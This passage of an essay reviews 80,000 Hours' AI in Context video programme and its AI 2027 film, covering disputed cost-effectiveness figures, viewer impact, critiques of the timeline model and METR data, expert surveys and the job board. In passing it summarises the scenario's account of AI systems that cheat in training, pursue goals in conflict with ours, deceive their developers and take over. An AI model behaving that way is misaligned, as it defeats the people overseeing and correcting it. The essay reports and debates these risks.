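Some readers objected to counting minutes. Michael Dickens argued that the hundredth minute somebody watches matters far less than the first, so the formula favours long videos. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch for an hour. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted on a video of under a minute. Dickens also recalculated the ranking in two ways that gave less weight to length, and AI in Context still ranked high. By views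 per dollar it came second, with 36, far behind Trazzi's TikTok clips, with 217. By a geometric mean of views and minutes it came first, narrowly ahead of AI Species.

Trazzi objected to the data and the weights. He told Abramovitch and Chen that they had undercounted viewing minutes for his short clips by a factor of ten. He also said they had entered his costs as $24,000 instead of $8,000, since he had spent four weeks on his grant at $2,000 a week. With his figures, his TikTok score rose from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. He pointed out that they had credited another group's podcast with the 17 million views of its whole YouTube channel, when the podcast had about one million. They had also assumed that people watch a third of a typical video, but his most popular podcasts averaged 12%.

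Trazzi's YouTube channel had a weight of 0.2, a sixtieth of the weight given to Miles, although one of Trazzi's most popular videos was an interview with Miles. Trazzi proposed 2.7, more than thirteen times as much, and the weights are loose enough that his figure isn't absurd.

Abramovitch maintained that Trazzi's costs were $26,000. He counted all 13 weeks that Trazzi had been posting, including unpaid ones, because he thought people could otherwise make a project look efficient by not paying themselves. He accepted that his data contained some mistakes and invited readers to enter their own weights. Miles then said that his funding was about $300,000, not the $1 million in the analysis, and that the analysis had left out most of the time people spent watching his videos. He estimated that the two errors together understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12.

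The figures for the AI 2027 film are more reliable, because Floyd supplied both its costs and its viewing data. But the dispute leaves little reason to trust the exact ranking of the channels, and every channel's score still depends partly on someone's opinion about whose attention is valuable.

### Who watched, and what they did

The video programme aims to cause career changes, raise the status of ideas about AI risk and move people to act. In September 2025 the team had not yet chosen how to measure any of these. Messinger said then that they were checking whether they could make good videos at all, and would think harder about the right audience later. By December she still had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed what anyone did.

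A reader from Animal Charity Evaluators objected that there are many documentaries about animal welfare but no clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals. Messinger agreed and replied, "we don't know how much impact we're having!" She called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to have some clarity within a quarter or two.

That was in January 2026, and 80,000 Hours does not appear to have published an answer since. Its advertisement in May gave view counts and mentioned a prize, the public-vote Webby award for documentary storytelling. In April, 80,000 Hours had advertised for an assistant to Floyd and listed "running viewer research" among the jobs for weeks when Floyd needed less help. This shows that the team meant to do some viewer research, but it doesn't suggest that the question had become urgent.

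Some of it would be fairly easy to measure, because the people who run the pages linked in the film's description can count the visitors it sends them. Trazzi has called for this, and gives an example of why views are a poor substitute. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations published a video devoted entirely to getting viewers to email their representatives through an online tool. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, a rate of at least 2.5%. A more polished film from the channel Rational Animations linked to the same tool and had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi understands from the people involved that it produced many fewer emails. The AI 2027 film is more like the Rational Animations one, since it left the practical steps to its links.

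Visits to the 80,000 Hours website fell in 2025, the year the film came out. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* attributes the fall to reduced marketing, which is plausible, and visits might have fallen further without the film. Still, millions of YouTube views did not bring enough visitors to the site to offset the decline.

### Later films and a narrower job board

The channel's third film, in early 2026, presented a complete argument for fearing a loss of control over AI. It drew on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who spent decades on AI safety research before turning to public persuasion. The film retold the book's central fictional scenario, as the first film had retold AI 2027, but it also explained the book's reasoning and said where the team disagreed. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours. He also spoke to Bill Foster, a US congressman;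 Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump; and Dwarkesh Patel.

The team thought its earlier films could have been clearer about what viewers should do next. It built a new landing page that directs people based on whether they want more background, more skills or a list of opportunities. A reader liked the film but suggested adding options for people who will not work in AI safety, such as donating or meeting others who share their concern.

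The programme had meanwhile doubled to four full-time staff, including Sage Bergerson, who joined to run operations. By May 2026 a fourth film was in production with Brooks as its creative lead, and the team was planning a second channel and looking at the Chinese platforms Bilibili and WeChat. The larger team makes the first film's cost of $0.11 an hour hard to repeat. Four full-time people work more than 2,500 hours in four months, and if most of that time goes into one film, matching that cost will require a far bigger audience than the Grok film had.

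80,000 Hours as a whole also moved further towards AI. The new edition of its career guide, due from Penguin Random House in May 2026, has two added chapters on AI. In July it stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The job board's manager had not expected that year's models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos, to improve so fast, and argues in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that experienced people can now do far more good by working on the transition to powerful AI. The board would keep junior jobs in the other fields, largely because they teach skills that people could later use on AI. It would also keep jobs in biosecurity and nuclear security.

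The manager considered the risk of losing part of the audience and thought it worth taking. About 88% of the board's users since the 2025 change of strategy had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI, and 8% had clicked only or mostly on other jobs. Those figures cover only people who used the board after the change, so they can't show how many others had stopped coming. The board now links more prominently to three alternatives, including Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good.

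Messinger had earlier accepted that the turn to AI was a loss for people who want effective altruism to stay neutral between causes, though she thought it was right for the world. In October 2026, she replied to another critic, writing in a personal capacity, "I think I might die, because we don't have control of AI." She added that 80,000 Hours had published a ranking of the world's problems for over a decade and had never pretended to have no opinion on which came first.

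## What viewers and critics said

Among viewers who rated the film on YouTube, 97.3% liked it. By December 2025 Messinger had counted 35,000 comments and 363,413 likes, which implies about 10,000 dislikes. Many commenters praised the lighting and the production, and some found Floyd so polished that they guessed he was AI-generated. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave good feedback. Two people from Constellation, an AI safety research centre, said the film was the one thing they would show a friend about AI risk.

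The recurring complaints were that the film set the United States against China, was alarmist and too speculative, and put too much faith in language models, which some commenters described as mere "prediction tools". A viewer of a video about AI 2027 develops the last point in *Superintelligence?*, a critique on a University of Texas website. The writer calls the scenario "wildly speculative" and argues that superintelligence must wait until researchers solve two problems: the models' weak grasp of context and a plateau in computing power.

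Likes and comments are weak evidence of what viewers as a whole thought. About 4% of views led to a rating and 0.4% to a comment, and people who leave after two minutes seldom do either. YouTube also tries to show a film to people who will enjoy it. Messinger and Floyd asked their own community to like the film and leave a comment, even a short one, to help it spread. Messinger's selection of comments is informal, and the same compliment about the lighting appears under both of the channel's first two films. One member of the effective altruism forum showed the film to some acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype or doom. The ratings don't include people like that unless they click "dislike".

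### A story without an argument

Matt Reardon, who used to work at 80,000 Hours, criticized the film in *Sadly, 80k*. He and Messinger co-host Expected Volume, a podcast of unscripted conversations, and spent its fifth episode on the film. Reardon counts the episode among the show's best. According to Messinger, Reardon's main objection was that the film doesn't make an argument, and he thought the Grok film did better.

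The objection is largely fair. Floyd explains how training can give an AI the wrong goals, and he cites real systems that cheated. But the plot depends on much more. AI must take over AI research, research must then speed up enormously, the resulting system must have lasting goals that conflict with ours, and it must be able to act on them before anyone stops it. For several of these steps, Floyd gives no evidence beyond saying that they happen. A viewer who doubts one of them gets little help in working out whether the conclusion holds without it.

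One reader on the forum LessWrong had already read AI 2027 but felt more emotion watching the film. A story can move people in a way an argument can't, but it can do so whether or not its forecast is good.

Messinger's team accepted much of the criticism. They made the third film, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly to go through a whole argument at least once. One viewer thought it might be too technical for a general audience, and another couldn't follow why its fictional AI behaved as it did. The team has not found a way to include the reasoning, which helps viewers check the argument, without making a film harder to watch.

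### Trust and missing caveats

A forum reader disagreed with Messinger and Floyd's view that a story needs less trust from its audience than an argument does. The reader argued that an audience has to take much more on faith when given a specific series of predictions than when given an abstract model, because someone presenting a model can state the assumptions and the alternatives for the audience to judge.

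They seem to have had different things in mind. Messinger and Floyd were probably right about what would keep people watching, since strangers can sit through a good story without trusting the presenter. But viewers do need trust to believe that the story might come true, and the film relies largely on reputations to earn it. In the transcript in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, Floyd opens by calling the scenario "thoroughly researched" and its authors "thoroughly impressive". He says the world "sat up and listened" to Kokotajlo, and introduces one prominent reader as the world's most cited computer scientist.

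Another forum critic wanted the film to say clearly that AI 2027 depends on its authors' subjective judgements. Viewers who don't share those judgements or trust the people making them have no particular reason to accept the conclusions. In a caveat, Floyd warns viewers that details may be wrong, without saying where the dates came from.

Some of the dates came from a timeline model, and critics say its design largely determines its results, whatever data go into it. The model uses an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI completes in half of its attempts. It estimates how many times this length must double before AI can do the work of the best engineers, and how long the doublings will take.

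If every doubling takes six months, ten take five years and twenty take ten years. But the team gave considerable weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take about 39 months and twenty take about 53. Even an infinite number would take only 60 months. In this version, assuming that AI has twenty doublings to go instead of ten moves the date by little more than a year, instead of five. The assumption of shrinking intervals therefore has a large effect on the forecast, and the evidence for it is thin by comparison.

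In September 2025, Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2029, mainly because his team had improved its model and the new version gave a different result. He was right to change his mind when he had a better model, but if redesigning the model can move the forecast by a year, viewers should treat any single date with caution.

Critics have also objected to the underlying data, which come from the evaluator METR. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that it was "misguided" to use METR's graph of time horizons to predict what future AI could do. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, found so many errors in the method that he thought nobody could draw meaningful conclusions from it. The forum critic who cited them described AI 2027 as largely an extrapolation of METR's graph.

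That overstates the graph's role. METR published it shortly before AI 2027 came out, when the team had already been working on the scenario for about a year. Kokotajlo says the data moved his forecast slightly later. So the graph affected the model, but most of the scenario can't have come from it.

A common defence of such forecasts is that a bad model is better than no model. One critic agreed that real data, where they exist, are better than intuition, but objected to made-up numbers. 80,000 Hours defended the film more modestly in its launch newsletter, saying that the scenario was worth taking seriously even for people who didn't accept all its claims, and that the film included some criticisms. This is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint about caveats. In her retrospective, Messinger wrote that commenters found the film too speculative, but she didn't discuss whether they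 were right.

### How much experts agree

The same forum critic accused the film of insinuating that most AI experts agree with the core of AI 2027, and cited two surveys. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published one in 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that existing approaches would scale up to AGI. The other, from the research group AI Impacts in late 2023, found median dates for AGI 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's, depending on how AGI was defined. The critic also named two Turing Award winners, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who think the AI safety community is wrong about the danger.

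Floyd plays objections from several experts. He says none of them doubts that a wild future is coming, which may be true of the people he chose, but a handful of interviewees can't show what share of the field agrees with them. None of them argues that current methods lack something essential, a view that 76% of the survey's respondents seem to have accepted. Floyd concludes nearly the opposite, that no "grand discovery" stands in the way.

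However, the survey and the scenario disagree less than they seem to. The AIs in AI 2027 depend on new methods as well as scale, including continuous learning and thinking in a form that humans can't read. Someone could therefore doubt that existing methods will scale to AGI and still expect researchers to find better ones soon. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably soon overcome one often-cited obstacle, its need for far more training than a human, and that an intelligence explosion could begin even if it doesn't.

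He distrusts forecasts of what AI can't do because past ones have been wrong. He says that prestigious experts used to claim deep learning could not handle causal reasoning or common sense, and that a few years later it could. One of the dissenters in the film uses the same kind of argument against him, pointing out that people have been wrongly promising AGI for more than a decade. Experts have erred in both directions, so neither record shows who is right. The two surveys show that the film made the field look more united than it was in July 2025, but they are too old to be good evidence of what researchers believe at the end of 2026.

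### Fear and what to do with it

One forum member said the film left them feeling "oh gosh, there's nothing I can do". They compared it to warnings that climate change would kill everyone by 2030, and worried about younger viewers, since many students will graduate after 2027. They wanted later films to include practical steps. But another viewer, who had been avoiding anything about AI 2027 to protect their mental health, found the film approachable and said Floyd's manner helped them get through the dark parts.

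The written scenario had drawn similar complaints. In *The future is constructed not predicted*, Jessica asks why the scenario presents its future as inevitable when its writers say in a footnote that they hope it won't happen. She and the person she interviews conclude that forecasts should empower people, partly because predicting something can help to bring it about. This also gives some force to the complaint about China, because officials in both countries have more reason to race if they come to believe that a race is unavoidable. Floyd says that the story isn't about one country being evil and blames competition instead, but that doesn't address the worry that such forecasts could make the competition worse.

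Kokotajlo doesn't recommend the slowdown ending. His team wrote it by looking for the smallest change to the story that could plausibly lead to an acceptable outcome. He calls it "an incredibly terrifying path for humanity to follow", because things could go badly wrong at every point. He would prefer domestic regulation and an international agreement. In probably most of the team's war games, players representing the United States and China wanted some kind of deal, but each side feared that the other would cheat.

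Kokotajlo wants much more research on verification. Governments would need to know where nearly all the advanced chips are, and ideally whether each chip is training a new model or only running an existing one. He thinks locating the chips is relatively easy, but telling the two uses apart without exposing state secrets will take more work. At present, the two sides would have to shut down each other's data centres and send inspectors to check that the chips were cold. Mentioning verification research would have given the film a more specific answer to what can be done, although few of its viewers could work on it.

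The AI Futures Project took the complaints about gloom seriously. Kokotajlo said in 2025 that many people had asked for a positive vision, and that the next scenario would describe what the world should do. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) discuss that scenario, which wasn't available to viewers of the 2025 film. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes how the United States and China could agree to slow down, though Kokotajlo doesn't predict that they will.

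### The job board

The angriest argument about the film was over its link to the 80,000 Hours job board. An academic who had written a policy report with OpenAI staff followed the links there soon after the launch. Three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while an article on whether to work at such companies was much harder to find. The academic guessed that if 1% of viewers considered changing careers, tens of thousands of people would follow the same route.

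The academic thought many of these people could end up making matters worse. Safety researchers at AI companies had often helped them ship products, and policy staff had made the companies look more trustworthy than they were. At OpenAI, almost everyone concerned about safety seemed to have left, including Kokotajlo. Universities had lost the independent researchers who might have advised governments. The academic suggested flagging such jobs as high-risk or sending people to the article first, and at least keeping the jobs off the top of the list during launch week.

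Geoffrey Miller, another forum member, went further, calling the AI industry "evil and reckless". He said the board advertised jobs in lobbying and in making AI more capable, as well as safety jobs that existed mainly for show. Barnes, who manages the board, replied that its policy was not to post jobs advancing capabilities at the leading companies, and asked Miller which ones he meant. Miller named none, and argued instead that nobody had shown that superintelligence could be reliably aligned, and that if it couldn't, all safety research at these companies was for show.

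Miller may have remembered an older policy. In February 2024, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours wrote that working at an AI company could be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the main reason for listing such jobs. The organisation became more cautious later that year. Barnes said that OpenAI had been manipulative and that he had lost confidence in its commitment to safety. He changed the job board's description of OpenAI to say that 80,000 Hours recommended only specific positions there, and he maintained that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer.

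A commenter named Jason found that hard to reconcile with the board's slogan, which describes the jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. If someone thinks prisons are deplorable, he said, they shouldn't advertise work as a prison guard as a way to advance social justice, even if a kind guard would do less harm than a cruel one. Barnes agreed with the principle and said the board would not list a job it considered harmful in the hope that a better person would take it, because that was "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". He said it listed jobs at AI companies because it believed they could do good.

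The film offers support for both sides. OpenBrain's safety team discovers the evidence against Agent-4 that leads to the committee's vote. But the committee of executives and officials can overrule the team, and in the race ending it does. Kokotajlo says that many people at real companies hope to win the race and then use part of their lead to work on safety, much as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending, and he disagrees with them. Whether a safety job at one of these companies does good depends heavily on whether its leaders would ever listen, and an applicant can't learn that from a job advertisement. 80,000 Hours could easily have adopted the academic's modest suggestions.

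### "Too speculative" in late 2026

Opinion about the pace of AI has swung twice since the film came out. Wiblin (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that many people's forecasts for transformative AI moved later in the second half of 2025. Kokotajlo's did too, and he cited both the revised model and a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI assistants while believing they were faster. He noted that the test put the AI at a disadvantage, because the programmers knew their large codebases well and mostly had little practice with the tools, but the result still made him discount the enthusiasm he heard from staff at AI companies.

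The mood then changed again. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, but two months later described them as "alien tools" that were shaking his profession. By mid-2026, Wiblin found the new evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it first appeared, because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

Later measurements strengthen the case for acceleration. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and they usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation. In September 2025, Kokotajlo put the doubling time at about six months, which would have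 taken a one-hour horizon in March 2025 to only about ten hours by now. The change of tasks makes the comparison inexact, but progress has clearly been faster than the trend he was using.

Language models have done tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, which is evidence against the claim that they can't become very capable because they only predict the next word. The sceptics who expected progress to stall soon after the film came out were wrong.

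Most of what frightened viewers has still not happened, and the scenario places much of it later. Its superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and Agent-4 in September. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027. METR's tasks largely involve software, and most have answers that someone can check. Success on them doesn't show that AI can run a research programme by itself, let alone that it would deceive its developers, take over governments and kill everyone.

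Kokotajlo has moved his dates earlier again. In a discussion in November 2026, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, which is roughly his view when AI 2027 came out. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, put the chance near 20%. In 2025, Kokotajlo had given a 10% to 20% chance that AGI would take much longer than about ten years, perhaps because the current boom fades.

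Erdil thinks the film's central event probably won't happen close to when the film shows it. But his estimate still implies a one-in-five chance within a little over two years, and a government that accepted that estimate would have good reason to start preparing now.
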